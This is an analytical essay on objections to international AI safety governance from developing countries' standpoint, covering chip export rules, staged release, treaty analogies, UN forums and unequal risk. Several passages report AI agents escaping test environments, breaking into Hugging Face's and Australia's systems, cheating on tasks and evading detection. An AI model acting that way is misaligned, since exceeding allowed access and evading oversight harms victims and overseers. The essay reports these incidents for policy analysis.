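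A developer that sells in several markets may have to pay to certify the same product separately for each regulator. Chatham House recommends common evaluation methods so that developers, particularly in technologically less developed countries, can show that they comply with several sets of rules without paying for a separate certification for each.

The American chip rule adds paperwork even for countries it does not name. Suppliers must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who ultimately owns them. If the data centre does not give enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before going ahead, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A data centre in Nairobi therefore has to find out who owns its customers if it wants to buy American chips, although Kenya is not on any of the lists.

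Rules about catastrophic risk cost the start-up little, because they mostly apply to much larger companies. Its compliance costs are more likely to come from rules on lending, hiring or medical advice, which address deployment risk. The objection about compliance costs is therefore a better argument for lighter duties on small firms, and for countries accepting one another's tests, than for having no rules.

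### Staged release of cyber-capable models

In 2026 the developers of the most capable models restricted access to some of the models' ability to find and exploit software flaws. The models refused some requests from ordinary users, while the developers gave testers they had selected fuller access. These restrictions are meant for safety, because a model that finds flaws helps whoever has it first. If defenders get it first, they can find flaws, software makers can fix them, and users can install the fixes before attackers have a comparable tool.

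Developers choose the testers and have no general duty to name them, so it is hard to know how many people outside rich countries had this access in 2026. The experience of Hugging Face, a Franco-American company that hosts open AI models, gives some idea of what lacking access is like. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the Security Council in September that OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into his company's systems. The company defended itself with a Chinese model because, he said, it had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools.

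A hospital in Accra under a similar attack would meet the same refusals from American models. It would probably have fewer engineers who could set up an alternative, and less chance of reaching the right person at an American developer. Delangue concluded that cyber defence will rest increasingly on open tools that organisations everywhere can afford, according to Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council* (2026). This was one incident, and he has an interest in saying so because his company depends on open models. But the incident is awkward for supporters of staged release, because a restriction meant to help cyber defenders hindered one of them.

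The best reply is that some restrictions protect people who never get access. A bank in Barbados runs much of the same software as a bank in New York. If a tester in California uses a restricted model to find a flaw in a common operating system and the developer fixes it, the Barbadian bank is safer as soon as it installs the update. Releasing the model to everyone immediately would give it to the bank and to criminals on the same day, and the criminals would probably use it first.

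This works less well for software that only one country uses. Suppose a local contractor built Ghana's tax collection system. No tester in California would have a reason to look for flaws in it, so its defenders would have no head start when attackers get a capable model. Developers could reduce this disadvantage by admitting national cyber-response teams from developing countries to the early stage, on the same terms as other testers. The restriction could stay, though these teams would need enough staff to use the access, and each added team would raise the chance of a leak.

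### The nuclear treaty and the ladder

The access objection draws on the memory of earlier controls, especially those on nuclear technology. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968, divides states into two classes. The five that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons if they joined. The other parties promised never to acquire any and accepted inspections.

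They got two promises in return. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to exchange equipment and knowledge for it. Article VI obliges them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to India's prime minister, attacked this bargain in "Against Nuclear Apartheid", a 1998 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. India had tested nuclear weapons that May, and Singh became its foreign minister in December. He argued that the five recognised nuclear powers relied on these weapons for their own security while denying that others might need them. He thought the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 had made this division permanent. He saw no principle that made deterrence legitimate for those five but not for India, and argued that if nuclear weapons were unacceptable, every country should give them up.

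The record on Article VI gives his complaint some force. Russia and the United States have far fewer warheads than at the height of the Cold War, but they still have thousands. Anews' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026) cites the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's count of about 4,400 in Russia's military stockpile and 3,700 in America's. Pakistan, whose foreign minister warns of gatekeeping, refused the lower status the treaty would have given it. Like India, it stayed out of the treaty and built nuclear weapons.

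Singh showed that the treaty was unequal, but not that the world would be safer with more nuclear states. The access objection has a similar gap. A country may be right that a restriction on AI is unfair, and everyone may still be worse off without it. In that case, the unfairness is a reason to apply the restriction to the leaders in AI as well, or to compensate those it holds back.

The economist Ha-Joon Chang made a related accusation about trade in *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002). He argued that Britain and the United States protected their young industries with tariffs and subsidies and, after becoming rich, pressed poor countries to do without them. The title comes from Friedrich List, a 19th-century German economist who accused Britain of climbing to wealth and then kicking away the ladder. In the AI version of the argument, the leading companies gathered text from the web without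 asking, released their early models after little outside testing, and grew large before governments had written rules for them, whereas latecomers would face audits and licences from the start.

Chang's argument fits the chip controls well, especially the exemption for American companies in Indonesia and Brazil. It fits computing thresholds badly, because those bind the most advanced developers. Some of what the leading countries did as they developed also endangered others. A country that once let its factories poison rivers can ask others not to do the same without kicking away the ladder, as long as it has stopped too. The argument gives latecomers a good claim to chips, training and open models, but little reason to skip safety tests.

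A similar bargain would also be harder to strike over AI because private companies own the frontier models, whereas governments owned the warheads and could make promises about them. An American president who promised to share the models would have to pay or compel the companies to do it. The companies already sell access to millions of foreign customers, though they can raise the price or withdraw the service.

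Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure how far a plant has enriched it, and the fuel in most power reactors is far below weapons grade. They cannot count the copies of a model's weights, and the same model may find a software flaw for someone who wants to fix it or someone who wants to exploit it. A right to peaceful AI modelled on Article IV would therefore be easy to honour but very difficult to police. Chips are physical and countable, which helps explain why governments that want to control AI usually start with them.

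Most importantly for the access objection, nobody has yet offered latecomers a bargain. When UN Secretary-General Guterres called for pacing in September, he also pleaded for developing countries not to be left out of AI's benefits, according to ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*. Two months later, at a summit in Barbados, he was still asking governments to begin discussions on a framework for managing the risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

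A country that cannot get a US licence for chips today has no equivalent of Article IV to invoke. It can turn to China instead, and Dar told the Security Council in the same speech that Pakistan was joining China's new AI cooperation organisation as a founding member.

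## The consent objection: rules on a universal risk made without most affected countries

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, stated the consent objection concisely at the UN General Assembly on 24 September 2026. Jahangir and Hendrix quote her as saying that AI is "a technology that will affect every State" and so "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". On the same day, South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, asked for an African "stake in shaping the rules". A day earlier, the Congolese foreign minister had told the Security Council that developing countries should not be "mere recipients of standards and norms" that they had too small a part in shaping, according to The Straits Times.

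A government could raise this objection even if it had all the chips it wanted and agreed with every safety rule. Suppose ten rich countries wrote an excellent standard for testing AI models, and Barbados agreed with every line of it. Barbados would still have a complaint because it had no vote, and improving the standard wouldn't resolve that. The complaint needs a principle that connects being affected by a technology with having a say over its rules, and political theorists disagree about what that principle is.

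### Who is entitled to a say

According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in making it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin found a circularity in this principle in "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007). Whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, which in turn depends on who takes part. Suppose ministers in London are deciding whether to require tests of a new model. Without tests, the model may help criminals rob a bank in Barbados, but with thorough tests it may not affect Barbadians. Whether Barbados should have had a say would then depend on a decision that the ministers had already made without it.

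Goodin's solution was to give a say to everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which on most questions would mean nearly everybody in the world. He knew how impractical this was, and also considered limiting a group's power to matters that affect only its own members.

The principle suits frontier AI unusually well. People who warn that a model could start a pandemic are saying that it puts everyone at risk, so they can't easily treat its governance as the business of a few countries. But the principle applies to a company's decision to train the model at least as much as to a safety institute's decision about how to test it. Goodin's alternative would restrict developers even more, since a country would have to ask outsiders before letting its companies build such a model.

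Some theorists prefer a narrower rule, the all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to those who must obey a decision. No Barbadian has to obey the British safety institute, so on this view Barbados has no claim to help run it. Indonesian and Brazilian companies have a much stronger claim to a say in American chip licensing, which determines what they may buy. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes a less direct kind of subjection, the "Brussels effect", in which countries end up conforming to EU standards that they had no vote on and that often overlook their priorities.

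International law starts from the consent of states. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no duties for a state that hasn't agreed to it. Twenty governments could therefore sign a treaty on AI testing without asking anyone else, and Barbados would have no obligations under it. By this standard, the current safety bodies have almost no legitimacy problem, because their members have mostly made non-binding promises to one another. But the standard is undemanding, because it ignores whether a poor country could realistically refuse and whether a government that signs represents its people.

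The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane thought state consent insufficient for both reasons, but they also thought global democracy out of reach for now. Their paper "The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions" (2006) proposes a standard between the two for institutions that claim a right to make rules and impose consequences for breaking them. Such an institution must have the continuing consent of democratic states, avoid taking part in serious injustice, do more good than any feasible alternative, and act in line with its declared aims. Outsiders must also be able to get the information they need to judge whether it meets these conditions and to challenge its goals.

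The network of safety institutes does fairly well by this standard. Most of its members are democracies that can leave when they like, and no other group of public bodies does the same work. It does worst on information, because institutes report to developers first and don't publish everything. A regulator in Dhaka may not be able to find out whether anyone tested a model in Bengali. In its defence, the network only tests models, which requires less authority than forbidding them. That defence would fail if governments made its tests a condition of selling AI.

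The political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argue in "Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance" (2022) that people judge AI governance too much by its results and too little by its procedures. They hold that legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, and conclude that much of the existing global governance of AI falls short of that.

They disagree with Buchanan and Keohane about how far good results can make up for missing participants. In a pandemic, results deserve great weight, since the people saved would probably forgive a flawed procedure. But nobody knows beforehand which body will get good results, and absent countries may know things that the members don't, as with the untested languages.

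### Who took part

The usual evidence for the objection is a count in *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 final report of a UN advisory body. Guterres had set up the 39-member body the year before, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. The body looked at seven AI initiatives outside the UN. Four were sets of principles or statements from the G7, the G20, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Global Partnership on AI. The others were the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI convention, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement. Of the UN's 193 members, 118 were party to none of the seven, including 48 of Africa's 54 states. Only seven countries were party to all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

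The number is weaker evidence about AI safety than its frequent use suggests. Only the two summit texts came from meetings about frontier AI, and several of the other initiatives belong to groups that most countries could not have joined. The count also leaves out the UN's own work, such as the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021. Because it counts states rather than people, it doesn't show that well over half of humanity lived in a country that had taken some part. China, India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria were each party to at least one initiative. Small and poor states, however, were largely left out, as the number suggests.

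The General Assembly responded in August 2025 by creating, without a vote, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Guterres chose 40 panel members from more than 2,600 candidates, and the Assembly approved his list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members recorded no vote. Because the experts serve as individuals, governments have no say in the panel's findings, although they could vote on its membership.

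Delegations from 163 countries attended the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, with more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations from business, civil society and research, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. allAfrica reported that Guterres later said 111 of these countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That can hardly be literally true, given the UNESCO recommendation, but the figure is close to the advisory body's 118, and he may have meant the same seven initiatives.

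The meeting ended with a summary by its co-chairs and no negotiated agreement. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points on which the co-chairs saw views converging: AI's promise for development, the divides in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. The list does not include catastrophic risk. People who want strict rules on frontier AI may worry that wider participation will dilute the agenda, while critics can reply that the four listed points are what most governments want to discuss.

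Participation was much narrower at the Security Council's AI briefing on 23 September 2026, where the speakers included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. The Council had already held formal meetings on AI under the British presidency in July 2023 and the American one in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Most UN member states had no chance to speak at the 2026 briefing. Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia did, because they held elected seats on the Council. The Council's composition matters more than a discussion forum's because the Council can bind every UN member, although a briefing creates no obligations.

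Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Britain and France wanted governments to do more and that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and emergency response. The United States opposed a global regulator.

Two days earlier, the president of Finland, Alexander Stubb, and the prime minister of Norway, Jonas Gahr Støre, had launched an appeal with 22 signatories. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) names them. They were Finland's president and prime minister, the president of the European Commission, and one leader or foreign minister from each of 19 other countries:

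- **Europe:** Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain
- **Asia and the Middle East:** Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
- **Africa:** Kenya and South Africa
- **Elsewhere:** Australia and Canada

Nobody from Latin America, the Caribbean or South Asia signed the appeal. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before they release a model, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the appeal is not binding and does not define the thresholds. By 20 November, 32 states and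 the European Commission had signed, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

The United States and China made the narrowest arrangement. Before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington that week, their officials had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. The NYU Center on International Cooperation describes the result as a narrow deal on incidents. The two governments also agreed to continue a dialogue on AI.

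The forums with the most participants have had the least power over frontier AI. In Geneva, 163 countries produced a summary, while the United States and China, which have about nine-tenths of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, dealt with each other directly. A warning between those two governments could stop an accident from becoming a war, which would benefit Barbados, but Barbados would have no right to hear the warning.

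### Nobody agreed to the risk either

People usually raise the consent objection against those who want to restrict AI. But if a restriction needs the consent of everyone it affects, so does exposing them to the risk, and developers did not ask countries such as Barbados before training frontier models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, partly acknowledged this when he told the Security Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", as Hürriyet Daily News reported.

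Rich countries have the same complaint. On the day Altman spoke, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation. Australia had not agreed to the access, even though it has a safety institute and had attended every important meeting since Bletchley.

Customers accept some risk when they buy an AI product, as a defender of the developers might say, but they can't consent for people who don't use it. A woman in Lagos who subscribes to a chatbot accepts some risk of bad advice. A pandemic would also reach her neighbour, who has never used the chatbot and hasn't accepted any risk from it.

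A better reply is that no society asks for consent to every risk. Airlines fly over people who never agreed to the chance of a crash, and requiring everyone's permission would ground every aircraft. Most people tolerate this because the risk is small, airlines follow safety rules, crash victims can claim compensation, and nearly everyone gains something from air travel. Frontier AI doesn't yet meet these conditions for most countries. The possible harm is far larger, the rules are mostly voluntary, and a Barbadian bank harmed by an AI system would have trouble suing a company in California.

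International lawyers have worked out a compromise for similar cases. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission adopted draft articles on preventing harm across borders. They apply to lawful activities that could cause significant harm in another country, and expressly include those with a low probability of disaster. The state hosting the activity must assess the risk, then notify and consult the states likely to be harmed. If they can't agree, the host state may still allow the activity, but it must take the other states' interests into account.

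The articles are not a treaty, and they cover only harm through physical consequences, so they would apply better to the release of an engineered pathogen than to theft from bank accounts. Still, they are a sensible model for AI because they give affected countries a right to information and a hearing but no veto. No government that hosts frontier AI developers has consulted affected countries in this way before a model's release.

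Mottley has asked for two further protections. At the AI safety summit that Barbados and the UN held in Bridgetown on 23 November, an interviewer asked her whether a developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the developer's models. According to allAfrica, she said yes to both and wanted the switch to be a condition of sale. Compensation would give a small country some protection from decisions it had no part in, if a court could enforce it. A kill switch would help less, because it could stop a faulty product from running in Barbadian hospitals but not an attack by an agent running in Virginia.

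The argument weakens the consent objection as a case for leaving AI developers unregulated. A government that says nobody may restrict AI without its agreement has to explain why companies may endanger its citizens without their consent. Few of the officials who raise the objection want developers left unregulated. Mottley, for example, wants governments to regulate.

### What a single refusal can block

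If every state had to consent, agreement would be very unlikely even among governments inclined to accept. Suppose each of the UN's 193 members had a 99% chance of accepting a safety treaty, independently of the others. The chance that all of them would accept is about 14% (0.99^193). If each had a 98% chance, the chance of unanimity would be about 2%. These figures are only illustrative because real governments influence one another, but one determined government could still block the treaty.

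The Conference on Disarmament, a forum of 65 states in Geneva, decides by consensus, so any member can block its work. In 2009 its members agreed to start negotiating a ban on producing the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons. Pakistan has blocked the talks ever since, arguing that a ban would lock in India's larger stocks. That grievance may well be fair, but without a ban India can keep adding to its stocks, so the veto has not protected Pakistan from the inequality.

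Requiring unanimity also favours AI developers, who can carry on until every country agrees. If 192 countries wanted mandatory testing and one did not, untested models would still go on sale, with consequences for all 193. Letting any state halt a model by refusing consent would be no better, because a single government could deprive the rest of benefits such as a new medicine. Mottley asked for an opportunity to shape the rules, which is more reasonable than demanding a veto.

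Agreements that require little of any state can still get nearly universal consent. At the Security Council, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed "narrow" agreements that every member state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). Most states have already renounced such weapons under a 1972 convention, so they would give up almost nothing by accepting the ban. Universal consent to pacing is much less likely because some parties would have to give up a great deal.

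### Small groups that act first

The practical alternative is for a small group to begin and for others to join later, mainly because this is faster. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, criticised the Finnish-Norwegian appeal because a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate while companies carry on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, with heavy fines or prison for executives, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. They could do this without the consent of countries such as Barbados. A group that restrains only its own companies has little effect on anyone outside it, apart from some delay in getting the product.

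Støre also found smaller groups such as the G7 and G20 more focused than the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. But the G7 has no member from the Global South. If governance starts in a small group, the founders choose the goals and procedures, and later members may only be able to accept them.

The agreement to protect the ozone layer is a good example of a treaty that started with some countries and later included the rest. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The signatories included Egypt, Ghana, Kenya and Mexico, but China and India stayed out, largely because rich countries had done most of the damage and substitutes would be expensive. In London in 1990, the parties set up a fund to pay developing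 countries' costs and gave donors and recipients equal numbers of seats on its executive committee. They also changed the voting rules so that any vote to tighten the limits would need a majority among developing countries as well as among the others. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every UN member had ratified the protocol. Their consent was not entirely free, because the protocol restricted trade with countries outside it, but countries that joined late could change the terms.

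The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, handled its expansion badly. The G7 founded it in 1989, and in 2000 it published a list of 15 countries and territories, none of them members, that it considered uncooperative. More than 200 jurisdictions have now committed to its standards, but only about 40 members set them. South Africa joined in 2003 and was the only African member for the next two decades.

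Barbados belongs to an affiliated Caribbean body, not to the task force itself. From 2020 to 2024, while Mottley was prime minister, it was on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of a country's GDP. The task force extended its duties to every country but let only its members make the decisions. This got governments almost everywhere to pass laws against money laundering, which a slower and more equal process might not have achieved.

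Countries that join late may or may not get a say in the rules on frontier AI. Any leader can endorse the Finnish-Norwegian appeal, but its text is already finished. The institution it proposes does not exist yet, so latecomers could still help to design it. After an online meeting with leaders from 31 countries, the organisers planned for experts from interested states to discuss possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*.

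Støre has compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, as Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports. That agency's 35-state board reserves 13 seats, spread across the world's regions, for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22. A similar board for AI would probably give permanent influence to India, Brazil and South Africa. Barbados could serve only when elected, but even that would give it more of a say than it has now.

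France's parallel effort included companies from the start. When Canada announced it had joined the Paris call for AI safety and security, BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* listed six countries and ten AI companies among the signatories. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. According to allAfrica, 18 heads of state and government had signed by the Bridgetown summit, where President Emmanuel Macron proposed making agreement to the call's principles a condition of access to markets. This condition will bind the people who create the risk if it applies to developers, but it will work much like the grey list if governments extend it to countries that buy AI or host data centres.

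Guterres wants his proposed risk framework to be "globally inclusive" and ready within a year, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, stressed that it would be neither a treaty nor regulation, Global Issues reported. That makes it easier for every state to take part, but a voluntary text can acquire force later, as the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations did without being a treaty.

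## The reply that frontier risks fall on everyone, and hardest on poor countries

Supporters of AI safety governance reply that a country doesn't have to build frontier AI to suffer from it. If they are right, preventing a catastrophe is part of development policy, and the development objection loses much of its force. The reply has four steps:

1. The worst harms from frontier AI would cross borders.
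2. Poor countries are less able to detect these harms, absorb the damage and recover.
3. A person in a poor country therefore stands to lose at least as much, on average, as a person in a rich one.
4. Poor countries therefore have an interest in prevention.

### The case that African researchers make

African researchers have made this argument. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a 2024 paper for a Canadian think tank, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues consider systems that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people, which they expected within five to ten years. They argue that the effects would be worldwide but worse in countries with weak state institutions, recurring armed conflict, high trust in technology or economies that depend on cheap labour.

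Some proponents of this reply cite the internet in Myanmar as a precedent. The share of the population online rose from less than 1% in 2011 to about 44% by 2020. People gained access to information and new ways to earn a living, but some used online platforms to spread hate speech, which worsened ethnic violence. Myanmar had almost no part in designing the technology and few defences against its misuse.

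Abungu and colleagues describe six dangers. One is economic. Companies in rich countries have moved telephone sales and IT support to poorer countries, where wages are lower. If AI does the work even more cheaply, the companies can bring it home, and the poorer countries lose jobs and export income. Another is deadlier armed conflict, on a continent that had more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups in 2017. They also fear lasting authoritarian rule, mass manipulation and the further subordination of local cultures. The sixth danger is that developers will build highly capable AI before they know how to make it act on human values, which could cause great loss of life and possibly human extinction.

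Only the sixth is clearly the kind of catastrophic risk that safety institutes test for. The other five are good reasons for African governments to pay attention to frontier AI, but someone who holds the development objection could accept all five and still ask why the institutes spend so much effort on pathogens. The claim that poor countries would suffer most also doesn't apply to extinction, which would kill everyone.

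An interest in prevention is of little use to a country that can't affect the outcome. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, argue that some developing countries can. All three belong to the ILINA Program, a research group in Kenya. They think that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil, and some coalitions, could be "fairly consequential" in governing catastrophic risk, for four reasons:

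- Developers may train advanced models in data centres on these countries' territory, where the host government can set conditions.
- Some of the people who rate models' answers, so that developers can train the models to behave better, work in these countries.
- Local programmers could adapt an open-weight model into a more dangerous one, so weak oversight in one country could endanger others.
- Developing countries have influenced earlier international negotiations, including those on climate change and patents.

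Some of these reasons hold up better today than others. The United Nations panel reports that developers are turning to synthetic data and automated feedback as good human-labelled data runs short, so the people who rate answers may matter less. American chip licensing gives the US government a say over many of the data centres. The point about open-weight models matters more now that the models are more capable.

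Singapore is also an odd example, since it is richer per person than most of Europe. The 2024 paper, with the same first author, leaves Singapore out of the Global South. The argument works best for India and Brazil, while Malawi would have influence mainly as a member of a coalition.

### Bengio's version

Yoshua Bengio has twice argued to the Security Council that countries share the danger from AI. In September 2025 he said that the risks of advanced AI were not "confined to a single nation's border", according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He thought governments should plan for a loss of human control even if its probability was small.

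A year later Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, called AI a threat that no member of the Council could contain alone. He named misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power as the three global threats. The last is close to what many critics in developing countries fear. He did not argue in either speech that poor countries would suffer more than rich ones, so he supports only the part of the reply that says the risks fall on everyone.

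### What "at least as much to lose" means

The third step is the hardest to establish. A country's expected loss per person is *p* × *q* × *d*, where *p* is the chance that a disaster happens somewhere in the world, *q* is the chance that it then reaches that country, and *d* is the average loss per person there if it does.

The first number is the same for everyone, so the step depends on *q* × *d*. If a disaster is half as likely to reach Malawi as Denmark, the average Malawian must lose at least twice as much as the average Dane for the step to hold. The step holds exactly for extinction, because *q* is 1 everywhere and everyone loses their life.

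The result also depends on how one measures loss. Danes would usually lose more money because they have more, but people in poorer countries may face more deaths or hardship. A family that spends most of its income on food suffers more from losing $100 than a family with savings does.

### A national cyberattack: Costa Rica and Ireland

In April 2022 Conti, a Russian-speaking criminal group, broke into the computers of Costa Rica's finance ministry, stole data and encrypted files. It demanded $10 million and later $20 million, which the government refused to pay. The group also targeted other public bodies. The ministry shut down its tax and customs systems, so customs officers returned to paper forms while goods piled up at the ports.

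Business groups put the losses at about $30 million a day. If that estimate is right, the attack cost the equivalent of about a sixth of Costa Rica's output, which was about $190 million a day that year. Some of the trade was only delayed, however. Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency on 8 May, his first day as president. On 31 May a second criminal operation, Hive, attacked the social security fund, which runs the public hospitals, and staff had to postpone tens of thousands of appointments. The finance ministry needed about two months to restore its main systems.

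AI could make such attacks more common, though nobody has suggested that these attackers relied on it. Conti needed skilled people to work on each victim, which limited how many governments it could attack at once. According to the United Nations panel, AI is quickly getting better at parts of this work. On a test that asks an AI agent to reproduce known flaws in real software, the best models succeeded 83.1% of the time in 2026, up from 22.6% a year earlier. One model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

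Costa Rica got help from Spain, the United States and several technology companies, and in 2023 the US government promised it $25 million to improve its cyber defences. If AI agents let criminals attack 20 governments in the same month, the same few helpers would have to choose among them. Small countries with little strategic importance would probably wait longest.

Ireland is a useful comparison because it has about the same population, is several times richer, and was attacked by Conti a year earlier. In May 2021 the group encrypted the national health service's systems. A review by the accounting firm PwC found that the service had no senior executive responsible for cybersecurity and only about 15 staff working on it. The criminals handed over the decryption key without payment after six days, but the health service still needed about four months to restore its systems. Its chief executive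 expected the recovery to cost at least €100 million.

So Ireland's wealth did little to protect it, though it made the costs easier to pay. Two cases can't settle whether poor countries recover more slowly, and Costa Rica is a weak test because it was an upper-middle-income country with a fairly capable state. Many other countries have much less money and weaker institutions. Interpol's *Africa Cyberthreat Assessment Report* (2025) found that only 30% of the African countries it surveyed had a system for reporting cyber incidents, and 19% had a database of threats. A government without either may not learn of an attack until it disrupts a basic function such as paying teachers.

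Slow updates add to the problem. When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can compare the new version with the old one to find the flaw, so anyone who hasn't installed the fix is in more danger than before. With AI's help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Firefox usually updates itself, but the software that runs a hospital or a power station often doesn't, and a hospital with two technicians will fall behind on installing fixes.

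But a country where clinics keep paper records and most people pay in cash gives an attacker less to break. The greatest danger may be in countries that have digitised faster than they have built defences. Kenya, where millions of people keep their money on their phones, may have more to fear from a cyberattack than South Sudan.

### A pandemic: vaccines and deaths

A pathogen that spreads easily would reach almost every country, so *q* is close to 1 for rich and poor countries alike, but the number of deaths would differ between them.

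People who argue that poor countries would fare worse usually cite the gap in access to COVID-19 vaccines. By mid-September 2021, about 60% of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, against 3% in low-income countries, according to a dashboard that the UN Development Programme and the World Health Organization (WHO) ran with Oxford University. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* (2022) that almost 600,000 more people would have survived if every country had met the WHO's target of vaccinating 40% of its population by the end of 2021.

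Rich countries had bought most of the early supply of Covid-19 vaccines. India, which was expected to be the main supplier to the international vaccine-sharing scheme COVAX, also stopped most exports for several months in 2021 while it fought its own outbreak. A poor country without a vaccine factory had to wait for rich countries' orders to be filled and for India to resume exports.

Deaths followed a different pattern. The WHO estimated that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic. The table compares each income group's share of those deaths with its approximate share of the world's population.

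| Income group | Share of population | Share of excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 9% | 4% |
| Lower-middle | 43% | 53% |
| Upper-middle | 32% | 28% |
| High | 16% | 15% |

The poorest countries had the fewest vaccines and, on these figures, the lowest death rate. Missing data may be part of the explanation, since many of these countries don't register most deaths and the WHO had to rely on models. Age explains much of the rest. COVID-19 mainly killed old people, and half the population of a typical low-income country is under 20. Lower-middle-income countries such as India had the highest death rate because they had older populations, weak hospitals and too few vaccines.

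A young population would not protect a country against a disease that killed children or young adults, and the influenza of 1918–20 killed young adults in large numbers. Christopher Murray and colleagues, in *The Lancet* (2006), found that it killed about 0.2% of Denmark's population and 4.4% of India's, and that income explained much of the difference between countries. They estimated that a similar virus in 2004 would have killed 62 million people, 96% of them in the developing world, which then had a little over 80% of the world's population. Modern medicine might have changed those figures, but a person in a poor country would probably still have been several times as likely to die as a person in a rich one.

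The third step is therefore plausible for a severe pandemic, but it depends on whom the disease kills. It is much less clear how much AI raises the chance of such a pandemic. The United Nations panel writes that AI is steadily lowering the expertise someone needs to make a biological weapon, but that the size of the risk and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic "remain poorly understood".

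### The AI agents that got out in 2026

The incidents of 2026 are the clearest evidence that a model can do harm far from where it was built. Bengio told the Security Council that AI agents had escaped containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and launched coordinated cyberattacks. The victims included Hugging Face and the Australian government, whose non-public files an OpenAI agent accessed in June, according to The Indian Express.

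The known victims were mostly in rich countries, so the incidents support the claim that frontier risks fall on everyone but do little to show that they fall hardest on poor countries. Agents seem to have gone where they expected to find something useful for their tasks, and most of the world's valuable computer systems are in rich countries. The pattern should be treated with caution because less well-defended victims might fail to notice an intrusion, but that possibility is not evidence that undiscovered victims exist.

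### What the UN panel found about the Global South

The United Nations panel appears to confirm that these risks fall hardest on poor countries. It describes the Global South as "disproportionately vulnerable to AI misuse risks" because local resilience and capacity to reduce harm are limited. Its chapter on security and the environment describes the Global South as "disproportionately exposed due to structural vulnerabilities", including reliance on foreign software and gaps in data that make AI work less well locally.

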